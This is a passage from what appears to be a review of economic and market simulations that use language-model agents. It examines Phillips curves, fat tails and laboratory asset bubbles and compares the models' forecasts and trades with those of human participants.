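| Behaviour | Strongest Phillips correlation |
|---|---|
| Willingness to work responds to prices | −0.80 |
| Spending responds to the state of the economy | about −0.43 |
| Willingness to work responds to employment | +0.40 (wrong sign) |

The published figure is −0.62. Li and colleagues attributed their curve to households spending less when unemployment is high, but the effect of this kind of behaviour levels off well short of that figure.

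Itkin's conclusion that a single aggregate number can come close to identifying the mechanism seems too strong. The published correlation of −0.62 comes from one 20-year run and has a rough 95% interval of −0.83 to −0.24, so an economy whose typical correlation is −0.43 could easily produce it in a single run. The conclusion also holds only if the price response is at the upper end of its estimated range. The agents' decisions are better evidence. Surrogates fitted to a real language model's answers do contain the price response, which is consistent with GPT-3.5's explanation in EconAgent, though lower spending may also contribute.

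The surrogates are also cheap. The main experiments gave EconAgent's monthly prompts to DeepSeek's chat model, and three thousand decisions cost $0.44 and six thousand cost $0.67. Surrogates with at least four inputs needed only one or two thousand decisions to get close to the right Phillips correlation, while extra data did not help those with fewer inputs. As far as the Phillips curve is concerned, a short formula can replace the model's response to EconAgent's long prompt about tax brackets, job offers and savings.

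Replacing agents with an average rule works here because every household reads the same inflation and interest rates. Itkin found that when agents react to posts from their own community or neighbours, as on a social network, the surrogates' error stops shrinking as the population grows and can increase.

### More households give a tidier curve

With surrogates copied from the hand-written rule, the Phillips correlation strengthened from −0.29 with 20 households to −0.86 with 500, even though the households' behaviour was the same.

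The cause is the random draw that decides whether each household works. If every household has a 7% chance of not working each month, chance alone moves annual unemployment by about 1.6 percentage points in an economy of 20 households, 0.7 points with 100 and 0.3 points with 500. In a small economy, this noise hides the response to prices. Surrogates fitted to DeepSeek's answers to a short prompt showed a weaker version of the same pattern, from −0.34 with 20 households to −0.61 with 500.

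This makes it hard to compare correlations across simulations of different sizes, because a team can improve its Phillips curve just by adding households. Li and colleagues and Liu and colleagues reran their economies with 300 households and found similar indicators, but they compared series such as inflation and did not report the correlation at the larger size, which Itkin's results suggest would have been stronger.

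A bigger simulation is not necessarily more realistic either. With the hand-written rule, 500 households already give −0.86, so millions would presumably give a value even closer to −1, which is nothing like US data since 1990. Real economies have oil shocks and changing expectations, which do not average out as the population grows.

### Reasoning and wording

Itkin then varied whether DeepSeek reasoned step by step before answering or answered directly, and whether the prompt described the same inflation figure in plain or stronger language. The surrogates received identical numbers in all four versions, so any difference had to come from DeepSeek's answers. The table gives the average Phillips correlation over 24 runs with 100 households, and the spread between runs.

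| | Plain wording | Stronger wording |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | −0.43 ± 0.18 | +0.04 ± 0.21 |
| Reasoning first | −0.73 ± 0.10 | −0.66 ± 0.12 |

Itkin concludes that reasoning, not wording, drives the Phillips curve, but this holds only in the bottom row, where the wording hardly matters. In the top row, a change of wording shifts the correlation by 0.47, more than the 0.30 that reasoning adds under plain wording, and eliminates the curve. A fairer summary is that reasoning strengthens the curve and makes it less sensitive to wording. It is unclear why, but a model that writes out its thoughts may go through the textbook argument that lower pay makes work less worthwhile, and then act on it.

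EconAgent falls between the two rows. Its monthly prompt asks for two numbers without any reasoning, but its households also reflect on the economy once a quarter. Its published correlation of −0.62 is within about one standard deviation of three of the four averages, so it rules out only the version with direct answers and stronger wording. We cannot tell from it which of the other three versions EconAgent most resembles.

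The 24 runs appear to repeat the market with the same fitted surrogates, so the spread between them leaves out how much DeepSeek's answers would vary if it were asked again. The market is a reconstruction, which Itkin checked against the original's rule-based version. Most of the decisions came from one model, and none came from the GPT-3.5 version that EconAgent used. Other models gave −0.78 and −0.84 with the same reasoning prompt, and no configuration reliably reproduced −0.62. Itkin calls the exact value a fingerprint of the model and the prompt. The study can therefore show what kind of decision can produce EconAgent's curve, but it cannot prove that such decisions produced it in the original run.

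### EconAgent with newer models

*Shachi*, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, splits an agent into a language model, a persona, a memory and a set of tools, so researchers can replace each one separately. Its team, led by So Kuroki, reran EconAgent with newer models, again with 100 households over 240 months. The Phillips curve and Okun's law appeared with every model.

The two regularities appeared in these runs even though the households had no memory module and so did not reflect at the end of each quarter. Li and colleagues had also removed parts of EconAgent, in ten-year runs. Without the reflections, inflation came close to 15% in the first three years. Without the perception module, which gives each household its personal details and its picture of the economy, inflation and unemployment became implausibly steady. Li and colleagues did not report how either removal affected the Phillips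 curve. Together, the two studies suggest that memory affects how stable the economy is more than whether it shows the regularities.

The models did differ in other respects. Unemployment was consistently higher with GPT-4.1 nano, and GDP grew much faster with GPT-4.1. The Phillips curves were at different unemployment levels and the Okun lines had different slopes, which *Shachi* interprets as different trade-offs between output and unemployment.

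The accounting identity behind EconAgent's Okun's law could explain the different slopes. If the rerun kept EconAgent's production formula and measure of unemployment, the slope is just the multiplier $u/(1-u)$, which is larger for any model whose households are out of work more often. The link between jobs and output would be identical for all the models. If the fast growth with GPT-4.1 is in nominal GDP, which Li and colleagues charted, lasting growth has to come mostly from rising prices, because real output in EconAgent cannot grow once all 100 households are working every month.

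Liu and colleagues claim that EconAgent fails at least one of the two tests, the Phillips curve and Okun's law, and a less successful rerun may explain this. They used GPT-4o mini for all their experiments. If they reran EconAgent on it instead of relying on the published results, a failure on the Phillips curve is quite possible, since a change of wording was enough to remove the curve from DeepSeek's answers. A failure on Okun's law is hard to imagine unless they changed how the economy computes output. SimCity, by contrast, kept both regularities when Feng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5.

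### The same traders with thin and fat tails

Itkin applied the same method to TwinMarket and got a different result. Two models, DeepSeek and TwinMarket's own GPT-4o, made trading decisions based on a short description of the recent price trend, what other traders were doing and the investor's own profit or loss. Surrogates fitted to either model's decisions followed trends, copied other traders and sold shares that had gained. Studies of real investors have found all three habits.

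In a market with a price-impact rule, these same traders produced an excess kurtosis near 0 when orders moved the price moderately and above 7 when orders moved it strongly, as mentioned in the previous section.

Whether a price rise dies out or grows depends on how far each order moves the price. In a made-up example, a 1% rise attracts enough buyers to push the price up another 0.5%, which attracts enough to add 0.25%, and so on, for a total of 2%. If each order moves the price three times as far, the first 1% leads to another 1.5%, then 2.25%, and the rise accelerates until nearly everyone has bought. Trend-following and copying produce fat tails only when the market is close to the point where such chains stop dying out. Itkin's traders were well below that point in the moderate market.

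Realistic-looking decisions do not guarantee realistic returns, and a researcher can infer little about decisions from fat-tailed returns without also knowing how strongly orders move prices. This does not show that the fat tails in TwinMarket come from its matching rule. Its investors read news and a forum, which the short description left out, and its call auction has no single number that sets how far an order moves the price. Settling the question would require running random or rule-based investors in TwinMarket's actual auction.

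### Five language-model traders among a thousand

In *Agent-Based Simulation of a Financial Market with Large Language Models*, Hashimoto and colleagues ran such a comparison in the opposite direction, starting with a market of 1,000 rule-based traders and replacing up to five of them.

Each rule-based trader forecast the price using its own mix of a pull towards fundamental value, the recent trend and noise. The replacements used Meta's small model Llama 3.1 8B to decide whether to buy or sell. The prompt described the trader's portfolio and past trades, the current price, the highest and lowest prices so far, and the balance of buy and sell orders. Rules then set the order's price, and its size was fixed at 100 shares, large enough for a handful of traders to affect the market. At each step, one randomly chosen trader placed an order in a continuous double auction, and each run covered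 500 simulated days. Hashimoto and colleagues ran every setting five times and compared the results with 18 Japanese stocks from 2015 to 2021.

| | Real stocks | No language-model traders | Five language-model traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 7.85 | 5.11 | 5.87 |
| Autocorrelation of absolute returns, lag 1 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Autocorrelation of absolute returns, lag 10 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
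| Correlation of volume and absolute returns | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Effect of closeness to the all-time high on the next 10 days' return | −0.073 | −0.001 | −0.131 |

The first four rows, computed from one-minute prices, are standard stylised facts, and the language-model traders made almost no difference to them. Hashimoto and colleagues count the facts as present in every setting because they check only whether each number is positive, so even a value of 0.01 counts as volatility clustering. The sizes match real stocks poorly with or without the language model. In the real stocks, the autocorrelation of absolute returns at ten minutes is still more than half its value at one minute, while in the simulations it falls almost to zero. The real correlation between volume and the size of returns is about six times the simulated one.

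The last row is where the language-model traders seem to matter. It measures the tendency of shares near their all-time high to earn lower returns afterwards. A coefficient of −0.073 means that a share at its peak gains about 0.7 percentage points less over the next ten days than a share 10% below its peak. The rule-based market showed no such effect, but with language-model traders the average coefficient was negative in every setting.

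The evidence is weaker than it appears in the table because the runs varied so much. With five language-model traders, the standard deviation between runs was 0.190, so the average of five runs has a standard error of about 0.085 and is only one and a half standard errors from zero. The effect also did not grow steadily with the number of traders: it was −0.067 with one, −0.032 with three and −0.120 with four. The average across all 25 runs with at least one language-model trader is about −0.078, which is clearly different from zero but only about two standard errors from the average of the five runs without any. The anomaly is probably real within this simulation, but its size is very uncertain.

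The traders' orders suggest a plausible cause. In one run they bought about as often as they sold (2,023 buys and 2,049 sells), but at new price highs they sold 291 times and bought 102 times. Hashimoto and colleagues attribute this to loss aversion, in which an investor measures gains and losses from a reference point such as the purchase price or an earlier peak.

Hashimoto and colleagues tested this interpretation by asking three models for single decisions, 100 times in each situation. When the model had bought shares at 300 and now had a gain, GPT-4o sold 97 times if the price was at its peak and 85 times if it had slipped from a higher peak. This shift fits an investor who sees the slip as a loss and takes more risk to recover it. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 7B sold 86 and 87 times, so the earlier peak made little difference to its decisions. With a loss, all three models mostly bought more,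 but they sold somewhat more often once the price had recovered from its low. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that a simulation can look plausible in aggregate while its agents lack the psychology they are supposed to have, and they recommend checking each model's decisions separately.

The selling at peaks has another possible explanation, which was not tested. The prompt tells traders "Try to keep your portfolio balanced" and to sell if they hold a lot of stock. A trader following that instruction will sell after a price rise because the rise increases the share of stock in the portfolio. This behaviour does not require loss aversion, and a one-line rule could produce it. The simulation also lacks a run in which the replacements trade at random with the same large orders. The experiment shows that these traders add something to the market that the original rule-based traders do not, but a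 simple rule might add it too.

The most useful lesson here is probably to test for a regularity that the older traders could not produce. Such a test had some power to detect what the language model contributed. The standard facts had none, because they were already present without language-model traders and stayed the same with them.

### How much the choice of model matters in markets

In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) replaced noise traders, who buy and sell at random, with language models. The market has one asset, whose fundamental value jumps from 100 to 120 after a third of the run and falls to 90 after two thirds. The more noise traders they replaced, the closer the price stayed to fundamental value. They tried Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, which can be ranked by a single trait, $\lambda$, the number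 of shares a model orders for each unit of difference between price and value.

The price rule explains why. The price moves by a fixed multiple $\delta$ of the average order, so a gap between price and value shrinks by the factor $1-\delta\lambda$ every round. After a jump of size $J$, the gaps over all later rounds add up to $J/(\delta\lambda)$. A model with half the $\lambda$ therefore leaves twice as much total error, and the average error multiplied by $\lambda$ should be the same for every model. Ross and colleagues report values of $\lambda$ of about 1.51 for Gemini, 1.25 for Haiku and 1.15 for Sonnet, with average errors of 1.33, 1.69 and 2.10. The products are roughly constant, at 2.0, 2.1 and 2.4, so the three models differ in this market mostly in the size of their orders. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, did worst because it was the most cautious.

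The traders' information mattered much more than which of these models they used. When Ross and colleagues gave every trader the same comments claiming that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high, the error in a market of only language models rose to between five and seven times the baseline. They also compared seven models' decisions in 64 situations, after removing the part explained by the gap between price and value. What remained of the decisions was more similar between more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. If this holds more widely, a simulation with several advanced models has less variety than its builders might expect, and so does a real market full of AI traders.

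Changing the number or design of the agents has had less predictable effects. In the six-day test by Cao and colleagues, increasing the number of investors from 50 to 500 cut StockAgent's typical error from 35.8 to 32.0 points but raised TwinMarket's from 31.0 to 34.6. With one run per setting, these differences may be due to chance. Cao and colleagues also described investors at five levels of caution, from risk-loving to very cautious, and asked for ten decisions at each level. In five of six combinations of system and investor type, the average order grew at least once as caution increased, when it should have shrunk. StockAgent's value investors, for example, placed orders worth 0.26% of their wealth at the second most cautious level and 2.10% at the most cautious. Ten decisions per level is a small sample, but even descriptions with the same meaning often led to noticeably different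 trades.

*Shachi* replaced StockAgent's agents with agents of other designs and compared how far the price moved from the first session to the last. Agents with no persona, memory or access to the message board produced 1.08 times as much movement as StockAgent's full agents. Agents designed for an auction game and for conversation tests produced 0.93 times as much. The size of the price movement barely depended on personas and memory, although these are a large part of what makes StockAgent's traders look like individuals.

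Changing the language model can matter far more. In the simulated markets of *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), results ranged from almost no mispricing with DeepSeek V3 to severe bubbles with Llama 3.1 70B. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found that each model has its own way of forecasting prices, and that markets with five Qwen3-14B agents and one other agent produced a bubble in every run. A researcher who tested only one model might therefore mistake its behaviour for that of language-model traders in general.

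## Laboratory markets run with language models in place of people

Unlike TwinMarket, laboratory markets have an exactly known fundamental value and a record of how people traded under the same conditions. The experimenter sets the dividend and the interest rate, so this value follows from simple arithmetic. Several groups of volunteers then each run through the same market for money, which gives a record of every price and forecast and shows how much the groups differ. Economists have run such markets since the 1980s, and their written instructions can go into a prompt almost unchanged.

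Laboratory markets are a stricter test of language-model agents than matching stylised facts. A simulated stock market only has to resemble real markets in general, but in a laboratory market the agents face the same situation as particular people did, so researchers can compare individual decisions as well as prices. This comparison is Level 3 on Axtell and Epstein's scale. The human benchmark is imprecise, however, because the volunteers are few and many are students.

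### Forecasts that feed back into prices

In the simplest of these experiments nobody trades. Six people forecast a price for 50 rounds, a formula turns their average forecast into the actual price, and those who come closest earn the most. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues gave language models a version that Peter Heemeijer and co-authors had run with people and published in 2009. It has two markets. In the first, high forecasts raise the price:

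$$p_t = \tfrac{20}{21}\left(\bar p^e_t + 3\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the price, $\bar p^e_t$ is the average forecast and $\varepsilon_t$ is a small random term. This is positive feedback, as in a share market, where people who expect a rise buy and so cause one. In the second market, high forecasts lower the price:

$$p_t = \tfrac{20}{21}\left(123 - \bar p^e_t\right) + \varepsilon_t$$

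This is negative feedback, as in crop markets, where farmers who expect a high price plant more and create a glut. The equilibrium price is 60 in both markets. If all six people forecast 70, the price without the random term is about 69.5 under positive feedback and 50.5 under negative feedback. The positive-feedback group is nearly right and has little reason to change its forecast, while the negative-feedback group is off by almost 20.

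As expected, prices in the human markets typically reached 60 within ten rounds under negative feedback but swung around it under positive feedback. In two of the three positive-feedback groups that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues plot, prices had not settled at 60 by the end.

A mechanical forecaster would reproduce much of this contrast. If each agent's next forecast is the midpoint between its last forecast and the last price, a forecast of 70 is followed by one of 60.2 under negative feedback and 69.8 under positive feedback. The negative-feedback market reaches equilibrium almost at once, while the positive-feedback market needs about 29 rounds to close half the gap. This difference in speed is therefore weak evidence of human-like behaviour, and the individual forecasts are more informative.

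### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as forecasters

To compare individuals, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted the same rule to every person and every agent:

$$p^e_{h,t} = \alpha_1 p_{t-1} + \alpha_2 p^e_{h,t-1} + (1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,60 + \beta\,(p_{t-1}-p_{t-2})$$

Participant $h$'s forecast is a mixture of the last price, the participant's own last forecast and the equilibrium price, plus a share $\beta$ of the latest price change. Among people, $\beta$ averaged 0.67 under positive feedback, so after a price rise of 3 they added about 2 to their forecasts. Under negative feedback, $\beta$ was zero. People followed trends only where there were trends, which the midpoint rule does not do.

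In the positive-feedback market, GPT-4's trend-following was close to the human value of 0.67, and in the negative-feedback market it stayed near zero. GPT-3.5 also followed trends under positive feedback, but more strongly than people do, and its prices made large, slow swings. Under negative feedback, its prices took about 25 rounds to settle, compared with 10 to 15 for GPT-4.

These results depended on the agents' memory, meaning how many of their own earlier answers, with the reasoning, they could read in addition to the full price history, which they always saw. GPT-4's prices did not converge in either market with a memory of one round, but did with three or more. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues recommend a memory of at least three rounds and a high temperature, which makes a model pick its words more randomly.

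Even with these settings, the agents varied less than people. Under positive feedback, the human forecasters fell into two clusters. One started from the last price and extended the trend, and the other adjusted its forecasts gradually. The models had no trend-extending cluster.

One bubble that GPT-3.5 produced also ended for a reason that seems peculiar to language models. Prices had risen for many rounds when one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5, which halted the growth. In its written reasoning for that round, the agent still predicted a further rise. Random sampling apparently caused the turning point, and the other agents then gradually followed the price down. The price chart looks much like one of human traders losing confidence, although no agent had changed its view when the growth stopped.

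### Trading a share worth exactly 14

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) has language-model agents trade shares over 30 rounds. Each agent starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each round a share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. At the end, the experimenter buys back every share for 14. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so at that price shares and cash earn the same average return. At a price of 28, a share would yield only 2.5%, and a buyer could profit only by selling to someone willing to pay even more.

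Nineteen human groups, made up of Caltech students and staff and people recruited online, played this market. Henning and colleagues then ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the same model in each market.

| Traders | Mean squared error from 14 | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Mistral Large | 5.7 | 2.4 |
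| Grok-2 | 17.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.4 | 5.1 |
| People (average price path) | 429.8 | 20.7 |

The last column is the square root of the one before it. People missed the value of the share by about 21, more than the share was worth, while the least accurate model missed it by about 5.

Three of the models still produced a bubble of some kind, and Henning and colleagues class those three as closest to people. This seems generous. Grok-2's price rose and crashed, with a correlation of 0.56 with the average human path, but GPT-3.5's price only rose, and Mistral Large's correlation was −0.11. Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 before recovering, which no human group did. Overall, Henning and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use such markets to mimic human data or to pilot experiments on people.

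They also mixed four copies of each model in markets of 24 traders. Prices stayed near 14 in two of the three runs, and the third had a bubble with a lower peak than the human average. The models' final wealth differed little, from 669 for Grok-2 to 690 for Mistral Large. A trader who never bought or sold would have finished with about 674 on average, so the gains from trading were small.

These six models do not represent language models in general. Shumiao Ouyang and Pengfei Sui ran nearly the same market for *Dissecting AI Trading*, with fourteen models and 20 rounds, and bubbles formed in some sessions but not others. The model traders showed the disposition effect, as human investors do, and forecast prices by extending recent changes. Trading volume was higher when their forecasts differed more, as theories of disagreement predict.

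Ouyang and Sui found one clear difference from people, in that the models' orders followed their forecasts much more closely. Studies of human investors find only a weak link between what they expect and what they buy, perhaps because of inertia, inattention or trading costs. Prices in a market of such models would respond faster to changes of opinion than prices in a human market, even if the models' opinions were just like people's.

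### A market that invites bubbles

*Machine Spirits*, by Maxime Saxena and colleagues, makes the widest comparison, running 15 models through an experiment that Cars Hommes and co-authors published in 2008. The experiment again has six forecasters, 50 rounds and a fundamental value of 60, and its price rule has the same numbers as the positive-feedback rule above. The important difference is that today's price depends on forecasts of tomorrow's price, and the forecasters know prices only up to yesterday, so they have to forecast two rounds ahead.

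This small change makes the market far less stable. Suppose the price has risen from 60 to 62 and everyone extends the trend in a straight line. In Heemeijer's market they forecast 64, and the next price is 63.8. The rises then shrink, and the price starts to fall just before it reaches 68. In the 2008 market they have to forecast two rounds ahead, so they forecast 66, and the next price is 65.7. The price then goes to 72.5 and 84.9, and keeps rising faster. The experimenters therefore capped forecasts at 1,000, and told participants about the cap only if they tried to exceed it.

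Saxena and colleagues count a bubble when the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three rounds. By this measure five of the six human groups produced one. The models fell into three groups:

- Five formed bubbles. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3, Ai2's OLMO3-7B-Think and Alibaba's Qwen3-14B did so in every run, and Qwen3-32B in 40% of runs.
- Seven formed no bubbles but made biased forecasts, meaning that their errors were systematic. They included GPT-4o Mini, GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemma, and in each case at least 79% of the agents were biased.
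- Three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, forecast 60 or very close to it throughout.

The last group behaved much as economists' standard assumption of rational expectations requires, which is that people's forecasts are right on average given how the market works. Gemini 3 Flash was the clearest example, with all six copies forecasting exactly 60 in every round.

Rational expectations also allow a certain kind of bubble. If everyone expects the gap between price and value to grow by 5% a round, the same rate as the interest on cash, nobody loses by holding the share, and the expectation comes true. At that rate, a gap of 10 would take about 93 rounds to reach 940, and the experiment has only 50. Four of the five human bubbles grew faster than 5% a round, which makes them speculative.

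### Qwen3-14B beside the human groups

Saxena and colleagues identify Qwen3-14B as the model that most resembles people. The table compares it with the human groups and two other models that formed bubbles.

| | People | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups or runs | 6 | 20 | 15 | 6 |
| Share with a bubble | 83% | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| Average overpricing (multiple of 60) | 2.4 | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
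| Peak overpricing (multiple of 60) | 12.2 | 14.3 | 6.1 | 12.5 |
| Rounds for the bubble to form | 15.6 | 6.6 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Rounds for the price to halve after the peak | 3.2 | 8.6 | 12.3 | 2.7 |
| Share of bubbles that were speculative | 80% | 95% | 100% | 17% |
| Share of forecasters who were biased | 69% | 75% | 40% | 22% |

Qwen3-14B's bubbles are close in size to those in the human groups, but the peak is the least informative of these rows because the cap on forecasts largely fixes it. If all six forecasters predict 1,000, the price is 955, which is above the fundamental value of 60 by 14.9 times that value. Any market in which forecasts keep climbing will peak near that figure. The human average of 12.2 is probably lower than the model's 14.3 mostly because one human group had no bubble.

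The frequency of bubbles distinguishes the models less well than it seems to. Bubbles formed in five of the six human groups, so the 95% interval for the human rate runs from about 36% to almost 100%. That range includes Qwen3-32B's 40% and nearly reaches Qwen3-14B's 100%.

Qwen3-14B does not reproduce the shape of human bubbles. Human prices climbed for about 16 rounds and then lost half their peak value in about three, while Qwen3-14B's bubbles formed in under seven rounds and took nearly nine to halve. On these two measures, one of the rational bubbles that Saxena and colleagues computed for comparison is closer to people, with 16 rounds to form and one to halve. It matches people poorly in other respects, because it has to start more than 400 above the fundamental value and contains no biased forecasters. Saxena and colleagues argue that Qwen3-14B matches people better overall than any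 rational solution does, which is fair for overpricing, volatility and bias.

The difference in shape could matter a great deal when testing whether a warning from regulators would stop a bubble, because the test needs agents that take about as long as people do to build one. Qwen3-14B's agents would leave regulators less than half as much time to act as people would.

Qwen3-14B formed bubbles consistently, in 56 of 58 runs across three temperatures and three memory settings, including no memory. GPT-4's need for a memory of three rounds therefore seems specific to the older models or to the other experiment. Qwen3-14B also showed no sign of recognising the 2008 study, whereas o3 did.

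### Six different models in one market

Repeated runs of a market with six copies of one model nearly always ended the same way, except with Qwen3-32B. Saxena and colleagues then put six different models in one market: two that always formed bubbles in single-model markets, two that were biased but formed none, and two that forecast the fundamental value. Bubbles formed in 52% of 50 runs. Some came early, others came only after 25 calm rounds, and some markets had several. Bubbles formed in 55% of runs at a low temperature and 41% at a medium one, with about 20 runs at each, so the variety came mainly from the mixture of models.

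The two most rational models, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, could have prevented large bubbles by forecasting the fundamental value of 60 in every round. The price could then never have exceeded roughly 650, whatever the other four agents forecast. Prices went well above that, so the two models must have stopped forecasting the fundamental value.

To see how this happens, Saxena and colleagues put either GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash in a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting 60, which earned them less than they could have made, and then switched to following the trend. GPT-5 Mini did so gradually, averaging the fundamental value with the trend, and slowed the bubbles. Gemini 3 Flash reasoned about what the other forecasters were likely to predict, and the bubbles in its markets rose and burst faster than with Qwen3-14B alone. It earned 536 points per round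 out of a possible 1,300, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320.

In a game that rewards accurate forecasts, it is sensible to abandon a correct valuation when everyone else is following a trend, and human subjects in similar experiments have done the same. It is therefore risky to call a model "rational" after testing it only with copies of itself. Markets that mix different models are more relevant to research on AI traders, since real markets will contain several companies' models.

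### Whether better models behave less like people

The experiments suggest that the most capable models behave less like people than earlier models did. In Henning's market, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o traded much closer to the fundamental value of 14 than GPT-3.5 did, and so much less like people. Saxena and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ji Wang, Yongxin Xu and Leping Zhang, who found that recent reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, forecast like fundamentalists. They call this "a paradox of model sophistication" in their subtitle.

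However, a model needs some skill to produce a human-like bubble, and loses the tendency when it has more. Saxena and colleagues averaged each model's scores on three hard tests of mathematics, science and programming into a capability index. They also showed every model the same gently accelerating price series and recorded how high a price it forecast. The weakest models formed no bubbles, mostly because they extended trends only weakly. Models of middling ability formed bubbles if they also extended trends strongly. The most capable models generally forecast 60 regardless.

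An experiment on Qwen3-14B supports the first half of this account. The model has a switch that turns off its step-by-step reasoning and changes nothing else. Bubbles formed in all 20 runs with reasoning on and in none of the 40 runs with it off. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' results point the same way, because GPT-4 resembled people more closely than the weaker GPT-3.5.

The evidence for the second half is thinner because it rests on three models from two companies, and Saxena and colleagues derived the two explanatory traits from the same 15 models whose behaviour the traits are meant to explain. OpenAI's o3 does not fit neatly, because it is a capable model but formed a bubble in every run, though few of those bubbles were speculative.

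Capable models may also look so rational here simply because they can calculate the right price from the instructions. These give the average dividend of 3 and the interest rate of 5%, and 3 divided by 0.05 is 60. People had the same numbers, and five groups out of six still drove the price to more than five times the right value. But shares in real markets don't come with two numbers that determine their worth. In Ross's market, comments that the displayed fair value was too high multiplied the pricing error at least fivefold. Capable models may therefore trade this rationally only where the right value is easy to calculate.

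How closely language models resemble people also depends on the type of decision. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested language models with experiments from psychology and economics designed to reveal human biases. More advanced models gave more human-like answers in tasks about preferences, such as attitudes to risk, but advanced large models often gave the rational answer in tasks about beliefs. Forecasting a price is a belief task, so these results agree with the laboratory markets. They also mean that a newer model could make a simulated trader's preferences more human-like and its beliefs less so.

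Upgrading the underlying model may therefore make simulated people less realistic. SimCity still produced a Phillips curve after Feng and colleagues replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-5, but that aggregate result is little evidence of whether the households had become more or less like people.

### Following the crowd

Bubbles can also grow because traders copy one another. Hansen and Lee, two economists at the US Federal Reserve, tested this in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (2025) with an experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino had run with 32 finance professionals. An asset is worth either 0 or 100, and its price starts at 50. Each trader gets a private signal, white for 100 or blue for 0, that is right 70% of the time. The traders act one at a time and can see what earlier traders did, and a market maker adjusts the price after each trade.

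In the first version all traders are informed, and the market maker knows it. After one purchase the market maker infers a white signal and raises the price to 70. A trader with a blue signal now has evidence of one white and one blue signal, so they value the asset at 50 and should sell. A trader with a white signal values it at about 84 and should buy. Traders in this version should therefore always follow their own signal.

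In the second version, there is only a 15% chance that the asset's value has changed; otherwise it stays at 50. The market maker cannot tell whether it has changed, so it moves the price cautiously. The informed traders know that it has, so a run of purchases gives them information that the price does not fully reflect. Buying can then be profitable even with a blue signal, and in that case herding is the best decision.

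Hansen and Lee classify a decision as rational if the trader buys on white and sells on blue. On average, the four language models made rational decisions 61% of the time in the first version and 97% in the second, compared with 46% and 51% for the professionals. Hansen and Lee conclude that trading on AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles caused by herding.

The second version uses the word "rational" too loosely. Hansen and Lee (2026), in a later presentation of the study, report that herding would have been more profitable in 37% of the models' decisions, and that the models never herded. In one example, four earlier traders had bought, one had sold, and the price was 62. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned that the asset was worth 70 with a white signal and 30 with a blue one, so it would buy on white and sell on blue. It ignored the other traders. Given their trades, the asset was worth 96 with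 a white signal and 83 with a blue one, so buying was right either way.

The same mistaken shortcut in the arithmetic, which produced apparently perfect rationality in the other market, probably explains a different error in the first version. The price there reaches about 84 after only two purchases, and a trader who always values the asset at 70 or 30 will then sell whatever the signal. Both Claude models in the study traded against the crowd in about 18% of their decisions.

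The share of rational decisions also varied widely around the average. In the first version it ranged from 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 98% for Llama 3 70B, and two of the four models scored below the professionals. Different personality descriptions changed the share considerably, but none made the agents follow the crowd.

Two groups can make the same share of rational decisions and still behave quite differently. When green stood for good news and red for bad, 98.5% of the models' decisions were rational. When Hansen and Lee swapped the two colours, the share fell to 50.8%, almost the same as the professionals' 50.9% in the second version. But a quarter of the models' decisions were now errors, buying on bad news or selling on good, against 0.5% for the professionals. The professionals, who saw white and blue, mostly fell short by declining to trade.

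### Prompts that restore human behaviour

Several models form bubbles, so a researcher who needs bubbles can use Qwen3-14B instead of Gemini. Defenders of using language models in place of people are therefore right, up to a point, that the models can behave like people if the researcher chooses the right one. They can also argue that the right prompt would have the same effect.

Prompts also affect bubbles. With its reasoning switched off, Qwen3-14B formed no bubbles in 40 runs. When Saxena and colleagues told it to look for accelerating trends, for example with quadratic or exponential models, bubbles appeared in 52% of 40 runs. Ouyang and Sui wrote prompts that encouraged particular biases and others that discouraged them, and bubbles grew or shrank accordingly. They suggest that regulators could use such instructions to restrain AI traders.

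Hansen and Lee's attempt shows how hard it is to bring models to the human level without overshooting it. When they added guidance on how to maximise profit in the second version of their market, the share of decisions in which the models herded rose from zero to 47%, compared with about 6% among the professionals. With the guidance, the models traded better than the professionals but did not resemble them any more closely.

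With enough attempts, some wording would presumably give 6%, or a bubble in five runs out of six, but the prompt would then be a hidden parameter fitted to the result. A prompt that recommends exponential forecasts also nearly writes the bubble into the rules. Choosing Qwen3-14B from 15 models because it resembles six human groups is a milder form of the same problem. Qwen3-14B failed a separate test based on the shape of the bubbles.

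Heemeijer's negative-feedback market would be a better test. People who chase trends when feedback is positive stop when it is negative, without being told to. Saxena and colleagues ran their models only under positive feedback, so it is unclear whether Qwen3-14B would also stop, and a model instructed to extrapolate exponentially might well not. GPT-4 did stop, with the same prompt design in both markets.

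## Single decisions compared with those of real households and investors

The human groups in laboratory markets are small, and forecasting a made-up price is an unusual task. Household surveys cover thousands of people and ask about ordinary decisions, such as how much of a pay rise to spend. Researchers can give a language model the same question and a real respondent's background, then compare the two answers. This tests the individual decisions that produce a simulated Phillips curve, rather than the curve itself.

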